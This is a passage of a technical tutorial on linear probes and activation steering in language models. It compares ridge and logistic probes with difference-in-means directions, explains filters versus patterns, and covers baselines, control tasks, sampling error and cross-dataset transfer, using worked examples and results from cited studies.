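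Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, trained a probe with ridge regression for an art installation. One of them rated all 529 paragraphs of Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon* from calm to hurricane, and the probe predicted these ratings from a small Llama model's averaged activations. They tested it on each paragraph after training on the other 528. The rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.67, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled the ratings. Neighbouring paragraphs often describe the same weather, however, so this test may somewhat overstate how well the probe would work on another book.

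### Choosing the penalty

A probe with more weights than examples can usually fit even random labels, and Alain and Bengio warned that its measurements would then be meaningless. They suggested reducing the number of weights by pooling the units or using a random subset of them. Today it is more common to add a penalty on the weights.

Without a penalty on the weights, logistic regression has no finite solution when some direction separates the training classes perfectly. Doubling weights that separate the classes always lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing during training. Their direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That direction depends only on the few examples nearest the boundary, so a handful of mislabelled inputs can change it considerably.

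In ridge regression, the effect of λ has a simple form. Take a direction along which the activations naturally vary (a principal component), and let s² be the sum of the squared activations along it. The penalty multiplies the weight on that direction by

s² / (s² + λ).

Directions along which the activations vary little lose most of their weight, while those with a lot of variation lose almost none. This removes noise, but also any feature that the network encodes in small differences.

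The same λ can have a strong effect on one network and a negligible effect on another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the average within-class variance per unit in three language models. It was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. A sensible approach is to express λ as a multiple of this variance, or to standardise the units, and then try values several powers of ten apart.

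### Taking the difference in means

The other procedure has nothing to tune. If μ₁ is the mean vector of the inputs with the feature and μ₀ is the mean vector of the others, the direction is

Δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

To classify a new input, the researcher computes Δ · x and compares it with the score of the midpoint between the means, Δ · (μ₁ + μ₀)/2. For example, if μ₁ is (4, 1) and μ₀ is (1, 1), then Δ is (3, 0), the midpoint is (2.5, 1) and the threshold is 7.5. An input with activations (2, 3) scores 6, so it goes into the class without the feature. The midpoint is a good threshold if the classes are equally common and equally spread out. Otherwise the researcher can keep the direction and choose a different threshold using validation data.

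Taking the difference of two averages is an old idea in statistics. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued for using it as a probe in language models, which they called mass-mean probing. They recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models at the full stop after simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and subtracted the mean for false statements from the mean for true ones. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, these directions classified statements from other datasets about as well as logistic regression did. They did worse in the 7-billion-parameter model.

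The difference in means, Δ, contains noise. Suppose a layer has 4,096 units, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the researcher has 100 examples per class. Each entry of Δ then has a variance of 2/100, and the total error in Δ has a length of about √(4,096 × 0.02) ≈ 9. If the true difference also has length 9, the estimated direction will be about 45 degrees off. With 1,000 examples per class, the angle falls to about 18 degrees. A direction this far off may still classify well, but researchers should be careful about interpreting its individual entries.

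### How the two directions are related

With yes-or-no labels, the ridge formula already contains the difference in means. If n₁ inputs have the feature and n₀ don't, then Xᵀy equals (n₁n₀/n)Δ, so

w = (n₁n₀/n) (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Δ.

The probe is therefore the difference in means after a correction for how the activations vary. When λ is very large, the matrix in brackets is almost a multiple of the identity, and w points along Δ. When λ approaches zero and there are enough examples, w approaches the direction of

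Σ⁻¹Δ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. It has each unit's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere. This is linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936. It maximises the distance between the class means relative to the spread of scores within each class.

Logistic regression has the same target under ideal conditions. If both classes follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, the logarithm of the odds that an input x has the feature is

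Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant.

Logistic regression fits exactly this form, so with unlimited data it also finds Σ⁻¹Δ, as Marks and Tegmark proved. With fewer examples than units, the penalty has more effect, and the fitted direction can lie anywhere between the two extremes.

The difference in means and the discriminant point in the same direction for every Δ only if the noise has equal variance in all units and is uncorrelated between them, which makes Σ a multiple of the identity. For other noise, they point in the same direction only if Δ lies along a principal axis of the noise.

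In practice, the two methods agree more closely in some cases than in others. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the directions from logistic regression and the difference in means in a Llama and a Qwen model, using the cosine of the angle between them. For compassion, the average cosine over layers was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen, or about 8 and 11 degrees. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, or about 37 degrees. Qwen's honest and dishonest examples also overlapped the most.

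### An example with two units

Suppose a layer has two units, and their average activations are (1, 0) for inputs with a feature and (−1, 0) for inputs without it. Within each class, each unit has a variance of 1, and the two units have a correlation of 0.8. The second unit has the same distribution in both classes, so its activation alone gives no information about whether the feature is present.

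The difference in means is (2, 0), which points along the first unit. A threshold of 0 misclassifies an input only if noise moves it more than one standard deviation towards the other class, so 84 per cent of inputs are classified correctly.

The inverse of the covariance matrix is

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1],

so Σ⁻¹Δ is proportional to (1, −0.8). This is the best linear probe, and it lies about 39 degrees from the difference in means. Its score is x₁ − 0.8x₂. The class means still score 1 and −1, but the variance of the score within each class is

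1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36,

which is a standard deviation of 0.6. An error now takes noise of 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations, so the probe classifies 95 per cent of inputs correctly.

The second unit helps because it measures the noise in the first. When x₂ is high, x₁ is probably too high, and subtracting 0.8x₂ removes the part of the noise that the two units share. This works only if new data have the same correlation. The table gives the accuracy of both directions when the correlation changes after training.

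| Correlation in new data | Difference in means | Probe trained at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 84% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 84% | 78% |
| −0.8 | 84% | 72% |

Marks and Tegmark followed the same reasoning. They applied the covariance correction when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, and used the plain difference in means on other datasets.

### Filters and patterns

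The probe in this example gives the second unit a weight of −0.8, almost equal in magnitude to the first unit's weight. A researcher who assumed that large weights show where the network encodes the feature would wrongly conclude that both units encode it.

Neuroscientists had encountered this problem earlier. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguished filters from patterns. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, while a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. In one of their examples, the first sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second sensor leaves only the brain signal. The pattern is (1, 0), because the brain signal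 appears only in the first sensor. They warned that a surgeon who used filter weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

A unit that carries the signal can also get a small weight, or one with the wrong sign, if it carries a lot of noise that other units cannot cancel. So a weight near zero does not prove that the unit lacks the signal.

Haufe and colleagues gave a formula for converting one into the other. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to

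Σₓw,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of all the data. Entry j is simply the covariance between unit j and the probe's score. In the two-unit example, multiplying the within-class covariance by (1, −0.8) gives (0.36, 0), and using the covariance of all the data only changes the length. The second unit's entry is now zero, as it should be.

Sadeghi and Becker show that, in general, converting the linear discriminant into a pattern gives the difference in means. The linear discriminant and the difference in means are thus a filter and a pattern for the same feature, and the covariance matrix converts one into the other.

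Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings from 64 sensors, where they knew the true pattern. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 measurements, in which the signal made up only a tenth of the data. Then they compared each result with the true pattern:

| Weights | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Logistic regression, penalty on absolute weights | 0.65 |
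| Logistic regression, penalty on squared weights | 0.76 |
| Patterns converted from any of these | 0.96 to 0.99 |

Each sensor's covariance with the label, which is proportional to the difference in means, did as well as the converted patterns. The filters also changed far more from one dataset to the next. A penalty brought the weights closer to the truth but did not make them safe to interpret. A penalty that sets most weights to zero can select a few sensors even if the signal appears in all of them.

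The weakness of a pattern is that it includes everything that differs between the classes. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, the difference in means will include length as well as truth. Haufe and colleagues point out that correlated signals affect filters too, and that no analysis of the recordings alone can separate the signals. A pattern converted from a probe is only as good as the probe, so they suggest checking the probe's accuracy before interpreting its pattern.

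### When the class means coincide

Suppose a layer's activations form four tight clusters of equal size at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the label is the product of the two coordinates. The first two clusters are positive and average to (0, 0), as do the other two, which are negative. The difference in means is therefore zero, although the two coordinates together determine the label exactly.

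Training a linear probe doesn't help. In the ridge formula, Xᵀy is zero, so every weight is zero. Logistic regression gives the same result and assigns every input a probability of one half. No other direction does better, since the scores of both classes are symmetric around zero and the AUROC is 0.5 for every w. (With a threshold chosen by hand, a line can put three of the four clusters on the correct side, but neither training method looks for such a line.)

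The four clusters illustrate a general rule that a logistic probe finds no direction when the two classes have the same mean. If the weights are zero and the intercept b matches the class frequencies, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is proportional to Δ. When Δ is zero, the loss is therefore already at its minimum and the weights stay at zero, whatever the shape of the data. When Δ isn't zero, gradient descent takes its first step along Δ and corrects for the covariance in later steps. Because of this correction, the probe can separate the classes better than Δ does when the difference in means is small.

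*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that logistic regression can separate classes better than a difference of means because it uses all the training activations, not just the class means. This is true when the means differ at least slightly.

The problem can arise with real features. For statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", one coordinate might represent whether the first number is larger, and the other whether the statement uses "larger" or "smaller". The statement is true when the two agree, which is the four-cluster case. Marks and Tegmark found something similar in LLaMA-2-13B, where true and false statements separated in one direction when they used "larger" and in the opposite direction when they used "smaller". In the 70-billion-parameter model, the "larger" and "smaller" statements separated in the same direction.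 But even in the 13-billion model, probes trained on both kinds together were more than 95 per cent accurate on statements about Spanish words, so its activations must also have contained a direction for truth that the two kinds shared.

One remedy is to add products of activations to the probe's inputs, although a layer with 4,096 units has more than eight million pairs. Another is to use a small neural network as the probe. Either can solve the four-cluster case, but the probe then computes the product itself. Its success shows that the layer contains the features needed for the product, but not whether the network ever combines them.

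### Building a probe from roles and fillers

A researcher who knows how a network arranges information should be able to write down a probe without training one. Zhang and McCoy (2026) tried this in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They used tensor product representations, an older idea from cognitive science that treats an input as a set of fillers in roles. In the sequence 2, 1, 7, the fillers are the numbers and the roles are the first, second and third positions.

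Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. To combine them, one multiplies each entry of f by each entry of r, which gives a table written f ⊗ r. The tables for all the pairs are then added up. Zhang and McCoy's hypothesis is that a network's activations are a linear transformation of this sum:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b.

They recorded a frozen network's activations and trained W, b and the filler and role vectors to reproduce them. They then used the trained values to build a probe for each role. The probe first reverses W and b to recover the table. It then multiplies the table by a vector whose inner product is 1 with the chosen role's vector and 0 with all the others, which leaves only the filler in that role. Finally, it compares this filler with the vector of every possible filler. All three steps are linear, so they combine into a single matrix of probe weights.

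Zhang and McCoy tested the method on small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, and on six larger models that read sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The constructed probes were about as accurate as trained ones. In some of the recurrent networks, both kinds did worse at the same positions. But when the approximated activations replaced the real ones, the networks produced the right output 99.97 per cent of the time on average, so a linear probe's failure at a position in those networks didn't mean that the information was missing.

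In Haufe and colleagues' terms, the hypothesis describes how the data arise, and the probe is a filter derived from that description. The probe's weights therefore have an explanation that a trained probe's weights lack. For example, all the position probes reuse the same vectors for the numbers.

The method still needs labels, because the researchers specified the roles and fillers of every input by hand. The evidence also comes from very regular inputs. The fitted formula explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in models built to produce sentence representations, but Zhang and McCoy report only that it explained more than 60 per cent in ordinary language models. It is not yet clear whether the approach would work on free text, where roles vary from sentence to sentence.

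### Detecting features and changing behaviour

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of the two procedures. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of two layers in two Gemma models. A language model wrote the texts containing each concept. Each method had 144 training texts per concept, half of them containing it, and about 72 test texts. Some test texts were deliberately difficult because they used a word from the concept in another sense.

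To test steering, the researchers added each direction to the activations while the model answered instructions. A judge model then gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low rating on any one of them lowers the score sharply.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
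|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The two procedures tied on detection. But a classifier that only counted words did nearly as well, which means many of these concepts were easy to spot, and the test may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The paper also describes pooling inconsistently, taking the maximum of the token scores in one place and their mean in another, and this choice can change results considerably.

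In a harder test, Wu and colleagues lowered the share of texts containing the concept to about 1 per cent. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that contain the concept with the share of texts containing the concept that the method flags. The score for the difference in means fell from between 0.90 and 0.93 to between 0.71 and 0.79, depending on the layer, and the score for the probe fell from about 0.91 to between 0.68 and 0.73. The trained probe was therefore not always the better detector on this benchmark.

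On steering, the difference in means scored more than twice as high as the probe, and the two-unit example suggests why. Suppose a researcher wants to change an average negative input until the probe gives it the same score as an average positive one. Using the difference in means, the researcher adds (2, 0), which turns the negative class mean into the positive one. Using the probe's direction, the researcher adds about (1.22, −0.98), which moves the first unit only part of the way and changes the second, even though the second has nothing to do with the feature. Later layers therefore receive a smaller change from the first unit and an unrelated change from the second.

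Marks and Tegmark's results depended on the size of the model. They moved activations along each direction to make a model treat false statements as true, and scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for as much confidence as in a true statement. With directions from statements about cities, the difference in means scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and logistic regression scored 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.58 and 0.55 respectively. Logistic regression scored higher in the larger model at making true statements look false, with 0.99 against 0.89.

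Effective steering also doesn't prove that a direction represents the intended feature. Marks and Tegmark computed another difference in means by comparing likely with unlikely endings of text that had nothing to do with facts. Steering with this direction scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They suspect this is because likelihood and truth were closely correlated in their test statements.

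Both studies compared only the two extremes, so they could not show whether something in between would be better. Sadeghi and Becker filled this gap with the family of directions

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ,

which runs from near the linear discriminant to the difference in means as λ grows. Apart from its length, this is the ridge solution for yes-or-no labels. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models with about 8 to 12 billion parameters. They also set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Without this adjustment, a direction could win simply by disturbing the model more.

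In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the range of directions that steered best lay closer to the difference in means than the range that detected best did. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction had a 27 to 56 per cent stronger steering effect than the difference in means itself. This advantage shrank or vanished when the researchers matched the texts they used for detection and steering. For a third concept, whether the model had a correct answer available, the best directions for detection and steering were less clearly separate.

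*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* suggests, by contrast, that logistic regression may be preferable when the classes overlap, because it then optimises the boundary between them. This is a good argument for using logistic regression for detection. For steering, the cosines the paper reports show only that the directions differ, and Sadeghi and Becker's results give reason to expect the probe's direction to do worse.

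For detection, a sensible default is a probe with a penalty chosen on validation data, if new inputs will resemble the training inputs. The theory for this case is solid, though the gain can be too small to notice. The difference in means is at least as good when there are few examples or the inputs will change. For intervention, the difference in means is the better starting point. The evidence for this is fairly consistent in models with up to about 13 billion parameters and weaker above that. Neither direction performed nearly as well as prompting on the benchmark, so a researcher who only wants different behaviour should usually change the prompt first.

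Some projects use both a difference in means and a trained probe. Wei and colleagues steered their model between calm and storm with a difference in means, computed from the 74 calmest and 117 stormiest paragraphs. They then used a ridge probe, trained on all 529 paragraphs, to choose the generated passages that scored closest to the intended wind force. The probe's scores for the resulting text had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the intended force. That figure is circular because the same probe was used to choose the passages, so the artist also rated a sample without seeing the plan. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the intended force.

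The difference in means can also fail as a steering direction because it averages over inputs that need different changes. Mehrafarin and Konstas built a separate direction for each question by taking the average of the vectors that led to the right answer minus half the average of those that didn't. Turning the model's last vector before the answer towards this direction raised the accuracy of LLaMA 3.1 8B from 46 to 85 per cent, compared with 69 per cent when it reasoned in writing. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy fell back to 46 per cent. The method cannot yet answer new questions, because building a question's direction requires knowing the right answer.

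## Checking that an extracted direction is real

A probe that classifies 95 per cent of new inputs correctly may still not have found what the researcher was looking for. Its accuracy may come from the length of the texts, the probe's own computation or a quirk of the dataset, and the direction may be mostly noise. Researchers use four kinds of check, each of which detects a different error.

| Check | What the researcher does | Error it catches |
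|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Probes an untrained network, surface cues or random labels | Crediting the network with accuracy that comes from elsewhere |
| Stability | Estimates the direction again from separate examples | Interpreting sampling noise |
| Transfer | Tests the direction on data from another source | Taking a quirk of one dataset for the feature |
| Intervention | Removes or adds the direction while the network runs | Assuming that the network uses everything a probe can find |

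### Untrained networks and surface cues

One useful baseline is the same network before training, when its weights are still random. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small four-layer networks to output two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the networks computed both features correctly on new inputs. But even before training, a linear probe on the last layer before the output could predict the easy feature with at least 98 per cent accuracy.

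Random weights mix the inputs without erasing them. Each unit in an untrained network responds to a random combination of inputs, and with enough units a linear probe can weight their responses to isolate a single input. Finding the easy feature with a probe in the trained network is therefore almost no evidence that training put it there. This doesn't mean the trained network ignores the feature, since it had to output it.

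Another baseline replaces the activations with simple measurements of the text. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) used probes to predict how well people had mastered a foreign language from essays they had written in it. The probes scored 0.587 on average, where 0 is chance agreement with the human ratings and 1 is perfect agreement. A model given only essay length, average sentence length and average word length scored 0.446. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a classifier based on word counts as the baseline in one of its tests of moral content, and requires probes to beat it by at least 10 percentage points.

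The baseline needs as much data as the probe, because accuracy depends on sample size. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training. In simulations with no real effect, its test gave false positives 21.7 per cent of the time when the baseline had half as many examples as the comparison, and 6.7 per cent of the time when the numbers were equal.

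### Random labels

A researcher can also keep the activations and shuffle the labels. Nothing then connects the labels to the inputs, so the probe's accuracy on new data should be at chance. If it is higher, the researcher may have put related examples in both the training and test sets, or picked the best of many results.

The probe has to be refitted to each set of shuffled labels. Some researchers instead keep the fitted probe and resample the test examples, but this leaves out the variation that comes from fitting. In simulations in *Excess Separability*, this shortcut produced false alarms in 3.0 to 8.7 per cent of cases, compared with 2.0 to 2.5 per cent with refitting.

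Shuffling also works for a difference in means. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) applied this kind of control to published results for four models, each with two prompt formats. Meaningless directions scored between 70 and 116 per cent of the published values, and exceeded them in two of the eight cases. No model's published result was clearly above the noise under both formats. Reporting the maximum of several scores makes this problem worse, because a meaningless direction then has several chances to score well.

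### Control tasks and selectivity

Testing a probe on shuffled labels doesn't measure how much it can memorise. Memorising the random labels of training examples doesn't help it predict the random labels of new ones, so even a very powerful probe scores at chance. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed random labels that a probe could learn.

They studied parts of speech, such as noun and verb. A probe might predict these well just by recognising each word and memorising its usual label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which still uses the method, gives the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb" without using any information about its role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang therefore gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, and kept that label wherever the word appeared.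 A probe can do well on this control task only by identifying words and memorising their labels. They defined selectivity as

accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model released in 2018.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
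| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real task, but far better at memorising random labels. Even the linear probe learned most of those labels, so linear probes can memorise too. Cutting the nonlinear probe's hidden units from 1,000 to 10 made it much more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't reliably help.

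Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that accuracy might be slightly higher on the first layer because probes can identify each word more easily from it.

The method assumes that accuracy on the control task depends only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by replacing the trained language model with a random one, and control task accuracy dropped substantially. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the network preserves word identity well rather than that the probe is too powerful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a response to powerful probes. Selectivity is most useful for comparing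 different probes on the same activations.

### How complex a probe may be

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour simple probes, but Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. They took the aim of probing to be measuring the mutual information between a feature T and a representation R,

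I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the feature and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. A probe's average loss on new data can't be lower than H(T | R), apart from sampling error. Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a minimum for the information in the representation. For a yes-or-no feature with equally common answers, H(T) is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.6 bits shows that the activations contain at least 0.4 bits about the feature, while a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows at least 0.7. On this view, there is no reason to prefer the worse estimate.

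Pimentel and colleagues also use this theory to prove that a network's activations can't contain more information about a feature than the input does, because the network computes them from the input. If every sentence produces different activations, they contain no less. Measured this way, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing may not be well founded in this sense, and that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

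They also measured how much information BERT's activations add to what the word alone provides. For parts of speech, they found a gain in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, such as subject and object, BERT did better in every language they analysed, but by 12 per cent at most.

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) argued in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that the choice of probe should depend on the research question. If a researcher only wants to know whether a feature can be predicted from the activations, the probe can be as complex as necessary. If the question is whether the next stage of the network could easily use the feature, the probe should resemble that stage. A linear probe may then be too simple, because most layers of a network are nonlinear. If the question is how the network arranges the feature, the form of the probe is the hypothesis being tested.

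Using both linear and nonlinear probes seems the best way to resolve the dispute over them. A linear probe is needed to test whether a feature lies along a direction, and a nonlinear probe on the same activations shows how much information about the feature that direction misses.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports a large gap of this kind. While the language model DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about exam questions, an attention probe predicted its final answer with 88 per cent accuracy and a linear probe with 32 per cent. The attention probe was at chance when trained on random labels, which the paper takes as evidence that it was reading out information and not doing extra computation. But any probe trained on random labels with no pattern would be at chance on new questions. A more informative control task would have given every question on the same subject the same random answer.

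### How sampling error affects a direction

Take again the layer with 4,096 units, each with independent noise of variance 1, but suppose the true difference in means has length 5. With 100 examples per class, the squared length of the error is still about 4,096 × 2/100 = 82, compared with 25 for the true difference. The cosine between the estimated and the true direction is then about

5/√(25 + 82) = 0.48,

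which is an angle of 61 degrees. More than three quarters of the estimate's squared length is noise.

The estimated direction still classifies new inputs well. The class means are 5 × 0.48 = 2.4 apart along it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as it does in every direction. A threshold halfway between the means is 1.2 standard deviations from each, so it classifies about 89 per cent of inputs correctly, compared with 99.4 per cent for the true direction.

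| Examples per class | Cosine with true direction | Accuracy on new inputs | Cosine between two independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 88.7% | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 98.5% | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 99.3% | 0.97 |

Accuracy can therefore be high even when the direction is poor. With 100 examples per class, the direction would work reasonably well as a detector, but its cosine with any other direction would be far too low.

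Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, but the error still shrinks at the same rate. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) studied directions that separate examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random examples. It proved that, for both logistic regression and the difference in means, the variance of the direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Experiments on images, text, tables and multimodal data gave results consistent with this.

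Their result covers only the variation from drawing new random examples, because they kept the concept examples fixed. They mention that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used image dataset, has about 50 examples. In the 4,096-unit layer, 50 examples with the feature and an unlimited number without it would give a squared error of 4,096/50 = 82, the same as 100 of each. Repeated runs with the same 50 examples would produce almost identical directions, but the cosine between those directions and the true one would be only 0.48.

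### Comparing estimates from separate samples

In practice, researchers don't know the true direction, but they can split the examples in half, estimate the direction from each half and compare the two. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) gives the expected cosine between two such differences in means as

1/(1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d.

Here n is the number of examples per class before the split, d is the number of units, and ρ is the length of the true difference divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In simulations, the formula was accurate to within 0.0015. With 100 examples per class in the 4,096-unit layer, κ is 0.61 and the expected cosine is 0.13.

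The researcher can then work backwards. If the two halves have a cosine of r, the direction estimated from all the examples should have a cosine with the true direction of about

√(2r/(1 + r)).

For r = 0.13, this is 0.48, as before. Two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a direction with a cosine of 0.13 would be clearly above chance but still poor.

The halves should share as little as possible apart from the feature, because splitting the examples at random leaves the same confounds in both. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) examined directions for emotions in a speech model, using recordings of ten speakers. When all the directions came from the same ten voices, about a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions was due to the shared speakers. The paper therefore also compared directions from one half of the speakers with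 directions from the other half. Across the halves, anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise, while happiness had 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. Sadness was much more distinct, and its cosine with itself was at least 0.58 higher than with any other emotion. These margins separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it couldn't.

For paired examples, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures the average cosine between each pair's difference in activations and the mean difference. A low average can mean that the examples need different directions, but noise can also cause it. In the 4,096-unit layer, the difference between one example of each class would have a cosine of about 0.06 with the true direction, even though every pair has the same true direction. The measure works better for pairs whose two texts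 are mostly the same, because their differences contain less noise.

### When a direction transfers but changes its meaning

A direction can be stable within one dataset and still depend on that dataset. The usual test is to apply it, without retraining, to data from another source. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, did this for questions asked to persuade or to take a stance. They used 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit, and recorded the last token's vector in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached AUROCs of about 0.85 to 0.9 for Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 for Reddit. The directions still reached about 0.7 to 0.8 when applied to the other dataset.

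But the Twitter and Reddit directions had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.4 with each other. Yao and colleagues also ranked each dataset's questions twice, once with its own direction and once with the other dataset's. They compared the top fifth of each ranking by dividing the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was often below 0.2. At 0.2, the two lists share a third of their questions, whereas random lists would share a fifth.

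The two directions also gave high scores to different kinds of question. Among the Reddit posts, the Reddit direction gave its highest scores to long arguments in which questions introduced each new step, while the Twitter direction gave its highest scores to short jokes and expressions of surprise, such as "Wait, what?". The post with the second-highest score on the Twitter direction was one that annotators had labelled as asking for information.

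Sampling error may explain part of the low cosine, since the Reddit training set had only 384 examples, but it is less likely to explain such a clear difference in content. Two different directions can both separate the classes, so a good AUROC on new data is weak evidence that two datasets share one direction.

### When transfer fails

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages. They trained five kinds of probe on seven embedding models, which are networks that turn a text into a single vector. They first tested the probes on new essays from the same collections, then retrained them with one whole collection left out and tested them on that collection.

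| Average score | Same collections | Unseen collection |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Three surface cues | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Difference | 0.141 | 0.043 |

On unseen collections, the probes lost most of their advantage over counting words and letters. More complex probes and larger models didn't prevent this. The best score on familiar collections, 0.740, came from a nonlinear probe on an 8-billion-parameter model, but that probe scored only 0.473 on unseen ones. The best score on unseen collections, 0.520, came from a linear regression on a model less than a tenth the size.

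Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan concluded that the probes had learned properties of the collections, such as language and topic, rather than a general measure of proficiency. This is plausible, but the unseen collections were also harder to score well on. In the Italian one, for example, 96 per cent of essays were at two levels, and a narrow range usually lowers this kind of agreement score. The score from surface cues fell by 0.110 on the same test, so perhaps half of the probes' drop of 0.208 comes from the harder test. A new collection also often meant a new language, new essay questions and different raters, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these changes mattered.

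### Changing one thing at a time

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate such changes. They had a language model rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet writing. They trained logistic probes on four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to detect correct answers.

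On new textbook questions, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.775. Probes trained on shuffled labels had 0.488, which is close to chance. The table shows how much the AUROC fell when one thing changed.

| Change after training | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialties | 0.031 |
| New writing styles | 0.095 |
| Another exam collection, MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Another exam collection, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

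The direction transferred well between specialties and fairly well between styles, but on MedMCQA it was only slightly better than chance. When Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the format of the training questions, the AUROC barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559. They suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written, though they didn't test this directly.

The result for style depends partly on how they chose the layer. For each style, they reported the result from the layer that did best on the test questions, which favours the probe. Other ways of choosing the layer gave drops between 0.080 and 0.160, the largest of which is bigger than the drop on MMLU-medical.

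A detector with a fixed threshold could fail on a new writing style even if AUROC drops only slightly, because AUROC measures how well the probe ranks the answers and doesn't depend on a threshold. For one model, the best threshold for the probe's output ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the writing styles.

### Where transfer held, and which method did better

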